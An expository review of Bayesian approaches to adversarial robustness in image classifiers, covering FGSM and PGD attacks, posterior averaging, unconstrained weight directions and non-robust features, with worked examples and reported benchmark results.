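# Bayesian approaches to adversarial robustness: constraining parameter directions and detecting attacked inputs through posterior uncertainty

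## What is an adversarial example, and what is a Bayesian neural network?

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving correct answers when someone deliberately alters its inputs. Neural networks trained in the ordinary way have almost none. Changing every pixel of a photograph by an amount too small for a person to notice can turn a correct classification into a confident wrong one. An input altered in this way is an *adversarial example*. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, credit Szegedy and colleagues with first observing the problem in computer vision, in 2014. Researchers have since found it across vision and language tasks.

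A *Bayesian neural network* (BNN) has a probability distribution over its weights, the numbers adjusted during training, instead of a single value for each. Bayesian approaches to robustness start from the suspicion that attacks exploit accidental features of one particular set of weights, which other sets that fit the training data equally well would not share. If so, keeping the whole distribution might make attacks less effective, or at least detectable.

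### Finding the worst input within a budget

An image classifier takes in an image $x$, which is a long list of colour intensities, and outputs a probability for each class. Its *loss* on an image with true label $y$ is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that it assigns to $y$. Write $L(w, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $w$. Training holds the images fixed and searches for weights that make the loss small. The attacker holds the weights fixed and searches for a change $\eta$ to the image that makes the loss large:

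$$\eta^{*} = \arg\max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w,\, x+\eta,\, y)$$

The number $\epsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. The norm $\|\eta\|_\infty$ is the largest change to any single intensity, so the attacker may change every intensity, but none by more than $\epsilon$. The *epsilon-ball* around $x$ is the set of images the attacker can produce within this budget. If the network misclassifies $x + \eta^{*}$, that image is an adversarial example.

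Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, with a budget of 8/255. Each photograph is 32 pixels square and has 3,072 colour intensities, which run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may change each one by at most 8. Some work instead limits the Euclidean length of the change (the $\ell_2$ norm), which lets the attacker use the whole budget on a few pixels. Both definitions assume that $y$ is still the correct label for every image in the ball.

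For a deep network the maximisation is non-convex, and attackers settle for approximations. The cheapest one needs a single gradient. Let $g = \nabla_x L(w, x, y)$ be the list of rates at which the loss rises as each intensity rises. For small changes the loss grows by about $\sum_i \eta_i g_i$, and each term is largest when $\eta_i$ has the same sign as $g_i$ and the full permitted size. That gives the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

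$$\tilde{x} = x + \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x, y)\big)$$

The predicted rise in loss is $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The sum has 3,072 terms, so thousands of imperceptible changes can add up to a large effect. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the method, argues that networks are vulnerable to this effect because they behave too much like linear functions of their inputs. The attack requires one run of backpropagation, which also computes gradients during training. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Checking a single network's confidence is therefore not a reliable way to detect attacks, since it can stay high when the answer is wrong.

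*Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(w, x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size. If an intensity has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original value, the projection $\Pi$ moves it back to the edge of the allowed range. It also keeps the result a valid image. Although the method is called gradient descent, its steps are meant to increase the loss. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) attack their training images with ten steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. FGSM relies on one linear approximation across the whole ball, which can be poor at the edge. PGD needs the approximation to hold only over each short step, so it usually finds inputs with higher loss.

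Both methods require *white-box* access. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (Wang, 2026) uses the usual distinction, in which a white-box attacker has full access to the model's internals and a black-box attacker typically sees only its outputs. Researchers assume a white-box attacker when they want to know how a defence performs in the worst case.

A successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists for that image, but a failed attack may have missed one. This can happen because of *gradient masking*, where the gradients are zero or uninformative even though adversarial examples exist nearby. *Robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within the budget, is therefore an upper bound on the model's true robustness, and it drops whenever someone finds a better attack. Most current work reports robust accuracy under AutoAttack.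 *RobustBench*, the paper behind the field's main leaderboard, describes AutoAttack as an ensemble of white- and black-box attacks.

### From one set of weights to a distribution

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. A second run from a different random start ends with another, often with nearly the same accuracy, and nothing in the training data favours either. Bayesian inference treats the weights as an unknown quantity and asks how probable each setting is, given the data $D$, which consists of $N$ images $x_i$ with labels $y_i$. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

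$$p(w \mid D) = \frac{p(D \mid w)\, p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D \mid w) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(y_i \mid x_i, w)$$

The *prior* $p(w)$ is the distribution over weights before any data. A common choice gives every weight an independent Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$. The *likelihood* $p(D \mid w)$ is the probability that a network with weights $w$ assigns to the correct labels of the whole training set. The *posterior* $p(w \mid D)$ is the product of the prior and the likelihood, divided by the constant $p(D)$ so that it integrates to one.

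Suppose that two settings $w_1$ and $w_2$ fit the training data equally well. Their likelihoods cancel, and

$$\frac{p(w_1 \mid D)}{p(w_2 \mid D)} = \frac{p(w_1)}{p(w_2)}$$

So when two parameter settings fit the data equally well, the prior alone determines how much weight each one gets. Much of the dispute over Bayesian robustness stems from this dependence on the prior.

To classify a new image, a Bayesian does not pick a setting. The *posterior average* is the prediction of all of them, each in proportion to its posterior probability:

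$$p(y \mid x, D) = \int p(y \mid x, w)\, p(w \mid D)\, dw \;\approx\; \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} p(y \mid x, w_s)$$

In practice, people compute the right-hand side. They draw $S$ weight settings $w_1, \dots, w_S$ from the posterior, run the image through each network, and average the output probabilities. The random error of this estimate shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{S}$. If three sampled networks give the class "cat" probabilities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.10, the average is 0.65. Averaging the weights instead of the predictions would produce a single new network, possibly a bad one.

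A white-box attacker of a BNN has access to the sampled weights. The attacker solves the same problem as before, but with the posterior average in place of the single network's output. PGD still applies because the average is a differentiable function of the image.

The usual opponent of the posterior average in experiments is the *MAP estimate* (maximum a posteriori), the single setting with the highest posterior density. With the Gaussian prior, the logarithm of the posterior is

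$$\log p(w \mid D) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(w, x_i, y_i) \;-\; \frac{\|w\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2} \;+\; \text{constant}$$

Maximising this is the same as minimising the total training loss plus a penalty of $\|w\|_2^2 / 2\sigma^2$. This penalty is called *weight decay* because its gradient pulls each weight towards zero in proportion to the weight's size. A narrower prior (smaller $\sigma$) gives stronger decay. Training code usually averages the loss over the $N$ examples instead of summing it, which divides the penalty by $N$ as well. A network trained with weight decay is therefore already an approximate MAP estimate. It can be compared with a posterior average that uses the same prior, likelihood and data, so that the only difference is the averaging.

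Nobody can compute the integral exactly for a deep network, because the output depends on the weights non-linearly. Several methods approximate it. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo* (HMC) produces a chain of weight settings whose distribution approaches the exact posterior as the chain grows. Feng and colleagues call it the "gold standard", though it is practical only for small networks. *Variational inference* (VI) fits a simpler distribution, often a separate Gaussian for each weight, to the posterior as closely as the simpler form allows. Drawing weights from that distribution then takes little compute.

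*Monte Carlo dropout* produces many predictions from one trained network by switching off a random subset of its units on each pass. Researchers use the spread of those predictions as a proxy for the spread of the posterior. A *deep ensemble* is a handful of ordinary networks, each trained separately from different random starting weights. Researchers often average the networks' predictions as if the networks were draws from the posterior, although strictly they are not.

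### Two hopes

One hope is that a Bayesian neural network's predictions will be harder to attack. The training data leave many *unconstrained directions*, along which a network's weights can move without changing the fit. Such a move may still greatly change the output on an image that an attacker has pushed slightly away from the training data. A prior that keeps the weights near harmless values along these directions would leave the attacker less to exploit. Alternatively, if networks sampled from the posterior are each vulnerable in different ways, the vulnerabilities might cancel when their predictions are averaged.

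Averaging networks sampled from the posterior helps only to the extent that their weaknesses differ. If the training data lead every well-fitting network to rely on the same fragile feature, every sample will rely on it too, and averaging won't remove the weakness.

The other hope is that a Bayesian neural network can detect adversarial examples even when it misclassifies them. All networks drawn from the posterior fit the training data, so they agree on inputs like the training inputs, but they need not agree elsewhere. Their disagreement measures *epistemic uncertainty*, the part of the uncertainty due to not knowing the right weights. If adversarial examples lie away from the natural data, as early work on detection supposed, disagreement should rise on them, and a system could refuse to answer whenever disagreement passes a threshold. Researchers call this *selective prediction*. The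 maxout network's 97.6% confidence is not evidence against this method, because it comes from a single network and the method compares several. A better objection is that an attacker who knows about the threshold can look for inputs on which the sampled networks agree on a wrong class.

Feng and colleagues acknowledge that there are good reasons to expect some robustness from BNNs in principle, and they note that several papers took it as established. Their attacks succeeded against every BNN they tried, so both hopes need to be checked against the details of each experiment.

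### Where robust accuracy stands

Any Bayesian method has to compete with *adversarial training*, which uses no posterior at all. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) put it in the form that researchers still use, a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

$$\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\eta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(w,\, x_i + \eta_i,\, y_i)$$

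Each training step runs PGD on the current images, then updates the weights on the attacked versions as if they were ordinary data. The worst-case $\eta_i$ changes as the weights change, so it is not obvious that this update lowers the outer objective. The paper uses Danskin's theorem to show that, when the loss is continuously differentiable, the gradient at an inner maximiser is a valid descent direction for the outer objective. Because PGD only approximates the maximiser, the guarantee is also approximate.

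*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest accuracy for plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 74.97% under AutoAttack. RobustBench does not list that model. In April 2026 the leaderboard's top entry was a network from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). The best CIFAR-10 model that Huang and colleagues trained in 2026 scores slightly lower.

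| Training | Accuracy without attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (RobustBench) | 94.78% | 0.0% |
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, leaderboard entry | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Huang and colleagues | 95.13% | 72.03% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, leaderboard entry | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| Wu and colleagues | 95.76% | 74.97% |

The three recent models are all large, and all trained on large numbers of synthetic images from diffusion models, a kind of image generator. Small networks do worse. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) uses a fast form of adversarial training, and its ResNet-18, a much smaller image classifier, reaches 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack.

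Higher robust accuracies have been reported, but they are only upper bounds. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists MeanSparse, a modification of the Bartoldson network, as the most robust CIFAR-10 model, at 75.28%. That was its AutoAttack score, and the leaderboard now lists 73.10% because a stronger attack lowered it. Wang reports 76.4% after replacing the same network's final layer, but under a separate attack protocol, where the unmodified network scores 74.1%. This suggests a gain of about two points, if the result holds under other people's attacks.

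Bartoldson and colleagues fitted scaling laws to adversarial training and predicted that robust accuracy will rise slowly, with very large amounts of compute, and level off near 90%. In a small study, they estimated that human accuracy on attacked images also levels off near 90%, because some attacks within the budget produce images that no longer show their original class. These images violate the epsilon-ball's assumption that small changes preserve the class. This makes the realistic target about 90% rather than 100%, so the room for improvement above the current best is closer to 15 points than 25.

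Adversarial training has drawbacks that a Bayesian method might avoid. One is lower accuracy on unattacked inputs, which averages 87.49% across the 98 CIFAR-10 models in Bunzel's comparison and is 5.85 points lower on average for the ten most robust models than for the best ordinary classifier. *Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) also compared adversarial training methods as selective predictors, which reject inputs when their uncertainty is too high. It found that several methods raise robust accuracy but make uncertainty a worse guide to which answers are wrong. These networks make fewer mistakes under attack, but a rejection threshold can miss a larger share of them.

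Few Bayesian results can be compared directly with those in the table. Huang and colleagues explain that RobustBench excludes defences that rely on randomness at prediction time, because adaptive attacks frequently break them and evaluating them properly takes more care. This rules out BNNs that draw fresh weights for each prediction, so comparisons have to match the network size, budget and attack strength by hand. At 8/255, the accuracy under attack to beat is about 50% for a BNN built on a ResNet-18 and about 75% for a large BNN with access to synthetic data.

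## Which parameter directions does training leave unconstrained, and how can an attacker use them?

Posterior uncertainty reflects only what the training data leave unconstrained. Its usefulness against an attacker depends on which weight directions are unconstrained and whether the attacker needs them. This can be worked out by hand for a linear model with two weights.

### A model with one unused weight

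The model predicts $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$ and assigns an input to one of two classes by the sign of the prediction. It has ten training inputs. All of them have $x_2 = 0$, their squared $x_1$ values sum to 10, and the target for each is $y = x_1$. Suppose that the targets carry Gaussian noise of variance 0.1 and that each weight has a standard normal prior. Up to a constant, the log posterior is

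$$-\frac{1}{2(0.1)}\sum_{i=1}^{10}(x_{i1} - w_1x_{i1})^2 - \frac{w_1^2 + w_2^2}{2} \;=\; -50(1-w_1)^2 - \frac{w_1^2}{2} - \frac{w_2^2}{2}$$

The data enter only through the term $-50(1-w_1)^2$, which does not contain $w_2$. Completing the square for $w_1$ gives a Gaussian posterior with mean 100/101 = 0.990 and variance 1/101 = 0.0099. The posterior for $w_2$ is its prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. So $x_2$ is an off-data direction in input space, and $w_2$ is the matching unconstrained direction in weight space.

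If we train the same model by gradient descent on the squared error, without weight decay, starting from $w_2 = 0.8$, then $w_1$ converges to 1. But $w_2$ stays at 0.8 however long training runs, because the derivative of the loss with respect to $w_2$ is a sum of errors multiplied by $x_2$ values, which are all zero. The trained model predicts 0.3 for the input (0.3, 0). An attacker who changes that input to (0.3, −0.5) changes the prediction to 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, which flips the class.

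The Bayesian model behaves differently. The variance of its prediction is $0.0099\,x_1^2 + x_2^2$, leaving out the noise in the targets.

| Predictor | At (0.3, 0) | At (0.3, −0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from $w_2 = 0.8$ | 0.300 | −0.100 |
| MAP estimate | 0.297 | 0.297 |
| Posterior mean, with standard deviation | 0.297 ± 0.03 | 0.297 ± 0.50 |

In this example, the Bayesian approach both keeps the prediction stable and detects the attack, but only detection needs a posterior. The prediction stays the same because the prior for $w_2$ has mean zero, and the MAP estimate gets the same benefit without any averaging. (For nonlinear networks, a cancellation theorem gives conditions under which the sensitivities of sampled networks average out.) Detection relies on disagreement among models drawn from the posterior, about 28% of which give the attacked input a negative prediction.

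A narrower prior on $w_2$ makes sampled models more robust but attacked inputs harder to detect. If $w_2$ had a prior variance of 0.01 instead of 1, a single sampled model would be much harder to attack through $x_2$, but the standard deviation at the attacked input would be only 0.06. A data-dependent prior could shrink $w_2$ without shrinking $w_1$, but it would reduce the uncertainty at the attacked input in the same way.

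Adding weight decay to gradient descent would also pull $w_2$ towards zero, but slowly, because nothing else acts on it. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0005, $w_2$ loses 0.005% of its value per step and needs about 14,000 steps to halve. A network trained with weight decay may therefore fit its data perfectly long before it reaches the MAP estimate in its unconstrained directions.

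### Flat directions in larger networks

In a network with millions of weights, nobody can read the unconstrained directions off the inputs, but the curvature of the training loss gives them away. Let $H$ be the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss with respect to the weights. Near a minimum, moving a distance $t$ along an eigenvector of $H$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$ raises the loss by about $\tfrac{1}{2}\lambda t^2$. The *Laplace approximation* treats the posterior as a Gaussian around the MAP estimate, and with prior variance $\sigma^2$ its variance along that eigenvector is

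$$\frac{1}{\lambda + 1/\sigma^2}$$

The two-weight model has eigenvalues 100 and 0, which reproduce the variances 1/101 and 1. The data largely determine the weights along a direction with a large eigenvalue, while the prior largely determines them where the eigenvalue is near zero.

Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, prove the general version for linear models. With $n$ observations, $k > n$ weights and the same Gaussian prior on every weight, the posterior variance equals the prior variance in a subspace of $k-n$ dimensions. The subspace is larger if the inputs are redundant. The ten inputs above, for example, all lie on one line, so they fix only one direction. Maddox and colleagues count the directions that the data have determined using the *effective dimensionality*, the sum of $\lambda/(\lambda + 1/\sigma^2)$ over all eigenvalues. For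 the two-weight model it is 0.99.

Deep networks have a few large eigenvalues and many tiny ones. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) reviews the evidence for this pattern and finds that the eigenvalues decay exponentially in a trained model. By this measure, training leaves most directions in weight space almost unconstrained.

Maddox and colleagues moved trained networks along flat directions and found that predictions hardly changed on either training or test inputs. They suggest that approximate Bayesian methods could save computation by ignoring these directions. That is reasonable for ordinary accuracy, but test images vary in the same ways as training images, so the check would miss any change that appears only on inputs unlike the data. In the two-weight model, changing $w_2$ also leaves every prediction at $x_2 = 0$ unchanged,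 but a method that ignored $w_2$ would lose the only warning of the attack.

### Harmless symmetries and off-data directions

For a small change $\delta$ in the weights, a network's output at input $x$ changes by approximately $J(x)\delta$, where $J(x)$ holds the derivatives of the output with respect to each weight. Training leaves the direction $\delta$ unconstrained if $J(x_i)\delta = 0$ for every training input $x_i$. If $J(x)\delta = 0$ for every possible input, $\delta$ is a *symmetry* and changes nothing that an attacker could exploit. The directions that matter to an attacker are those for which $J(x)\delta$ is zero on the training inputs but large at some nearby input.

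Networks built from ReLU units have one rescaling symmetry per hidden unit. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so doubling all of a unit's incoming weights and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged on every input, including adversarial examples. An exact posterior may spread widely along these rescalings without adding any uncertainty to a prediction.

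Approximate posteriors can get this wrong. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, point out that they assign different densities to weight settings that compute identical functions, which breaks the link between uncertainty about weights and uncertainty about the function. A small calculation shows one way in which this goes wrong. Take a unit with an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1. The symmetry follows a curve on which the product of the two weights stays at 1. A Gaussian spreads along the straight line that touches the curve, where the weights are $1+t$ and $1-t$ and their product is $1-t^2$. At $t = 0.5$ the unit's contribution has fallen by a quarter. The sampled networks then disagree because of the shape of the approximation, and the disagreement says nothing about whether an input is unusual. (Singular learning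 theory deals with flat regions of this kind, where a Gaussian is a poor description of the posterior.)

One remedy is to use the derivatives directly. *Bayes without Underfitting* (Miani, Roy and Hauberg, 2024) builds a posterior only from weight changes that preserve the linearised network's predictions on the training data, and scales the method to vision transformers with 28 million weights. Under the linearisation, samples from this posterior agree on the training data but can differ elsewhere, and symmetries contribute nothing to those differences.

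Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks*, count the directions of each kind for a CIFAR-10 classifier with two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units and 410,880 weights. They rescaled the images so that the 100 input directions with the most variance, which hold 90% of the total, stood out clearly from the other 2,972. They then replaced the trained network with a linear comparison model that has the same weights and counted its flat directions exactly.

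| Effect of moving along the direction | Number of directions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the function nowhere | 383,232 | 93.3% |
| Changes it only along low-variance input directions | 26,748 | 6.5% |
| Changes it along the 100 main input directions | 900 | 0.2% |

So a flat direction picked at random is probably harmless, but one picked after setting the symmetries aside probably isn't. The comparison model's output function depends on only 27,648 numbers, one for each pairing of a colour intensity with one of nine independent outputs. The main directions of the data determine 900 of these numbers, and the other 97% correspond to $w_2$.

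Real photographs vary a little along the 2,972 minor directions, so training constrains the corresponding weights weakly rather than leaving them free. Most of the 383,232 symmetries are exact only in the linear model. The ReLU units give them a small curvature, and only the network's 256 rescalings stay flat. Kühn and Rosenow find that the ReLU network's flat directions lie almost entirely within the linear model's flat subspace, so the count is a fair guide to the proportions. However, their Hessian measures curvature on the training images, and ReLUs that break a symmetry only slightly on those images might break it more on an attacked one.

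### Initial weights that survive training

The two-weight model is linear, and its attack depends on an unlucky starting value. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, prove that the same thing happens in a neural network, and that the usual random start is enough to cause it. Their network has $d$ inputs and $m$ hidden units:

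$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot x)$$

The sign of the network's output gives the class. Training adjusts only the first-layer weights $w_i$, each of which starts as a random Gaussian vector with variance $1/d$ per coordinate. The output weights $u_i$ are fixed at $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$. The training inputs all lie in a linear subspace $P$ whose orthogonal complement has dimension $\ell$.

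The gradient of the loss with respect to $w_i$ is a weighted sum of training inputs, so every update lies in $P$. The part of $w_i$ orthogonal to $P$ keeps its random initial value, just as $w_2$ stayed at 0.8.

From this, Melamed and colleagues derive a lower bound on how steeply the output changes off the data. Let $k$ be the number of hidden units that are active at an input $x_0$ in $P$. With probability at least $1 - e^{-\ell/16}$ over the random start, the off-data part of the gradient at $x_0$ has a length of at least

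$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\ell}{2\,m\,d}}$$

For CIFAR-10, with 2,972 of 3,072 directions off the data and half the units active, the bound is 0.49. At that slope, a step of length about 2 would reduce an output of 1 to zero. This step is small compared with the input, which has a length of about 55 if each coordinate is about 1. Outputs near the decision boundary also stay small in this setting, because the loss stops pushing them up once they are well on the correct side.

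A further theorem constructs an adversarial example, which a steep slope at $x_0$ does not guarantee because units switch on and off as the input moves. The attack direction is the sum of the off-data parts of the weights of all units with negative output weights, minus the same sum for units with positive output weights. Moving a positively classified input in this direction raises the activity of the active negative units and does not raise that of the positive ones, so a long enough step flips the class. For a negatively classified input, the attacker reverses the sign. The direction doesn't otherwise depend on the input, so an attacker can compute it once and use it on every input as a *universal perturbation*. If a constant fraction of the directions is off the data, and a constant fraction of the units is active and opposes the current class, the required step length is proportional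 to $|N(x_0)|$.

The theorem requires $\ell \ge 32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$. With 2,972 off-data directions in 3,072 dimensions, that permits at most eight hidden units. Melamed and colleagues describe this condition as a limitation of their proof technique, and their experiments show the effect in wider and deeper networks. The theorem establishes a mechanism but does not measure how much of a real classifier's vulnerability comes from it. Haldar, Xing and Song (2024), in *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability*, extend the theory for two-layer ReLU networks to attacks that limit the largest change to any coordinate. They relate the strength of attacks on and off the data to the gap between the dimension of the data and that of the input space. They also prove that this gap does not reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs, so a normal test set would not reveal the problem.

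Melamed and colleagues prove that shrinking the leftover initial weights reduces the vulnerability to off-data perturbations. When the initial weights have standard deviation $\beta$, the off-data gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Reducing $\beta$ from the usual $1/\sqrt{d}$ to about $1/d$ makes this gradient so small that an attacker needs a perturbation about as long as the input itself. L2 regularisation, which here amounts to weight decay, multiplies the leftover weights by $(1-\eta\lambda)^T$ after $T$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ and decay coefficient $\lambda$, as it did with $w_2$. Both methods bring the unconstrained weights closer to zero, which is also their MAP estimate under a zero-mean Gaussian prior.

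Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 intensities per image, onto 32 dimensions and trained three-layer networks on it, dividing the first layer's initial weights by increasingly large factors. They then measured how far PGD had to move each of 200 inputs to change the network's prediction. Smaller initial weights made the networks more robust to attacks orthogonal to the data and to attacks in any direction, but had almost no effect on robustness to attacks confined to the 32 dimensions of the data.

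### Attacks on weights that the data do determine

Weight decay is routine in image classification, and it shrinks weights that the training data leave unconstrained. If those weights were the main cause of adversarial examples, it would be surprising that the ordinary classifier on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 0.0%. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers a different explanation, which is the main objection to the Bayesian approach.

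They define a *feature* as any function $f$ from images to numbers, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. For two classes labelled $y = \pm 1$, a feature is *useful* if it correlates with the label:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,] \ge \rho > 0$$

A feature $f$ is *robustly useful* if it stays positively correlated with the label $y$ under the worst perturbation $\eta$ within the budget, meaning that $\mathbb{E}[\inf_{\eta}\, y\,f(x+\eta)] \ge \gamma$ for some $\gamma > 0$. A *non-robust feature* is useful, but its correlation with the label disappears or reverses under attack. Ordinary training rewards a network for using any useful feature, whether or not a person could see it.

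To test whether real attacks exploit such features, Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each CIFAR-10 training image slightly until a standard network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, then labelled the image with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, because a picture of a dog might be labelled "cat". The researchers then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. It classified 63.3% correctly when the wrong classes were random. In a harder version, all images of a given class received the same wrong label, so a network relying on the images' visible content would consistently answer wrongly. The new network still classified 43.7% correctly, compared with 10% for random guessing.

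The new network learned a pattern that generalises to ordinary photographs, so the perturbations must have contained real evidence about the classes. If they had exploited leftover weights in the original network, the pattern would have meant nothing in ordinary photographs. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

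For a posterior this is bad news, because the likelihood favours predictive features and the sampled networks will tend to share them. Suppose a linear model has 100 inputs, and each weight has a posterior mean of 0.1 and an independent posterior standard deviation of 0.01. The data have determined every weight to within about 10%. An attacker changes every input by 0.1, always in the direction that lowers the output. The output moves by

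$$100 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 1.0$$

and the uncertainty about the weights adds a standard deviation of only

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.01^2 \times 0.1^2} = 0.01$$

As with FGSM, the attacker's small effects add up, while the hundred errors in the weights are independent and mostly cancel. The output moves by a hundred standard deviations, and practically every sampled model moves with it, so neither averaging the models' outputs nor checking whether they disagree protects against the attack. More training data would make detection harder, since the posterior would narrow and the output would still move by 1.0.

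Weights like these make sense for some data. Suppose each input averages 0.1 in one class and −0.1 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 1. Predicting the class from a single input is correct 54% of the time, while using the weighted sum of all 100 is correct 84% of the time. An attacker can reduce the latter accuracy to 50% by shifting every input by 0.1 towards the other class, which is only a tenth of the noise's standard deviation.

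A Gaussian prior doesn't help either, because its density depends only on the sum of the squared weights. A hundred weights of 0.1 have the same sum of squares as one weight of 1.0 and 99 of zero, so the prior gives both the same density. But the same attack moves the output by only 0.1 with the single nonzero weight, a tenth as far as with the hundred small ones.

### How common is each kind of attack?

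The objection is that fixing the bugs would still leave predictive features for attackers to use. It allows that some adversarial examples may not use such features. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) list "adversarial examples cannot be bugs" among the claims they never meant to make.

They were replying in part to Nakkiran (2019), who designed attacks to avoid shared features in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*. He trained one ResNet-18 as the target and ten more from different random starts. His attack pushes the target towards a wrong class while keeping the other ten on the right one. At a budget of 8/255, it fooled the target 98.6% of the time but transferred to a freshly trained network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD. When Nakkiran repeated the mislabelled-image experiment with these attacks, the new network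 classified 2.5% of ordinary photographs correctly, compared with 23.7% with PGD images. These perturbations exploit quirks of one set of weights, and ordinary networks have many such quirks.

Some vulnerabilities come from fitting noise and have little to do with off-data directions. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 to separate all-black images from all-white ones, with a little pixel noise and 10% of the labels flipped. A simple linear classifier would withstand changes of 0.9 per pixel. The network was robust after one pass through the data, but once it had memorised the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 per pixel made it misclassify almost every test image.

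*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) finds that non-robust features are of little use to self-supervised networks, which learn without labels, and concludes that these features are less fundamental than Ilyas and colleagues suggest. That may be right, but it does not help a Bayesian classifier much. The networks in its posterior all learn from the same labels with the same likelihood, so they can all rely on a non-robust feature that a differently trained network would ignore.

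In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) sampled images that a standard CIFAR-10 classifier assigns to a class with over 90% confidence. These images spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with 10 to 20 for natural images of a class, so almost any image is close to one that the classifier confidently misclassifies. This fits the idea that training leaves the network's behaviour undetermined away from the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because the perturbations made by Ilyas and colleagues taught a new network to recognise ordinary photographs, which they would not have done if they had exploited only undetermined behaviour.

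Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute adversarial examples to networks packing more features into a layer than it has dimensions. The features overlap, so an attacker can slightly activate many irrelevant ones to produce a large false signal in another. In toy models with 100 features and 20 hidden units, more overlap made the models easier to attack, and adversarial training reduced the overlap. If networks trained from different random starts pack their features differently, this interference would show up as disagreement among posterior samples. The toy experiments varied how often features occur and did not address whether packing differs between random starts.

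Crawford and colleagues made the most direct measurement. They attacked a ResNet-50 with 100 steps of PGD and showed each successful adversarial example to four copies trained from other random starts. Their score measures how much the attack changes the copies' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between natural images of the two classes. A score near 0 means that the perturbation barely affected the copies and the attack exploited something specific to the original network. The table gives the share of successful attacks that scored below 0.10. It includes a network trained with *sharpness-aware minimisation* (SAM), which optimises for weights whose neighbours also fit the data well.

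| Budget | Ordinary training | SAM | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | – |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | – |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on an ordinary network are quirks at very small budgets, but practically none are at the standard budget of 8/255. SAM, like a posterior, takes account of neighbouring weight settings. It raised robust accuracy at 1/255 from 66.5% to 79.1% and made quirks rarer. It did not increase the size of the perturbation needed to manipulate a shared feature, and at 8/255 its robust accuracy was 0.6%. If posterior averaging works in a similar way, it should help against tiny perturbations and fail at the budgets researchers normally test.

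The adversarially trained network looks more promising. At 8/255 its robust accuracy was 61.6%, and over a third of the attacks that still succeeded were quirks. A Bayesian method might therefore help more when combined with adversarial training than when used in its place.

These shares are only a proxy for what a posterior would show. Four networks trained by the same procedure may all end up in one small region of the posterior, so their agreement may partly reflect the procedure rather than the data. However, Ilyas and colleagues showed that attacks transfer between five different architectures, which makes it unlikely that the shared procedure explains most of the agreement.

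The shares of quirks and predictive features also depend on the attack. PGD follows the gradient, which predictive features dominate at larger budgets, so its perturbations rarely rely on quirks. Nakkiran's attack, at the same budget of 8/255, found a quirk for nearly every image tested. An attacker with that budget can usually use either, but only quirks are likely to cause disagreement.

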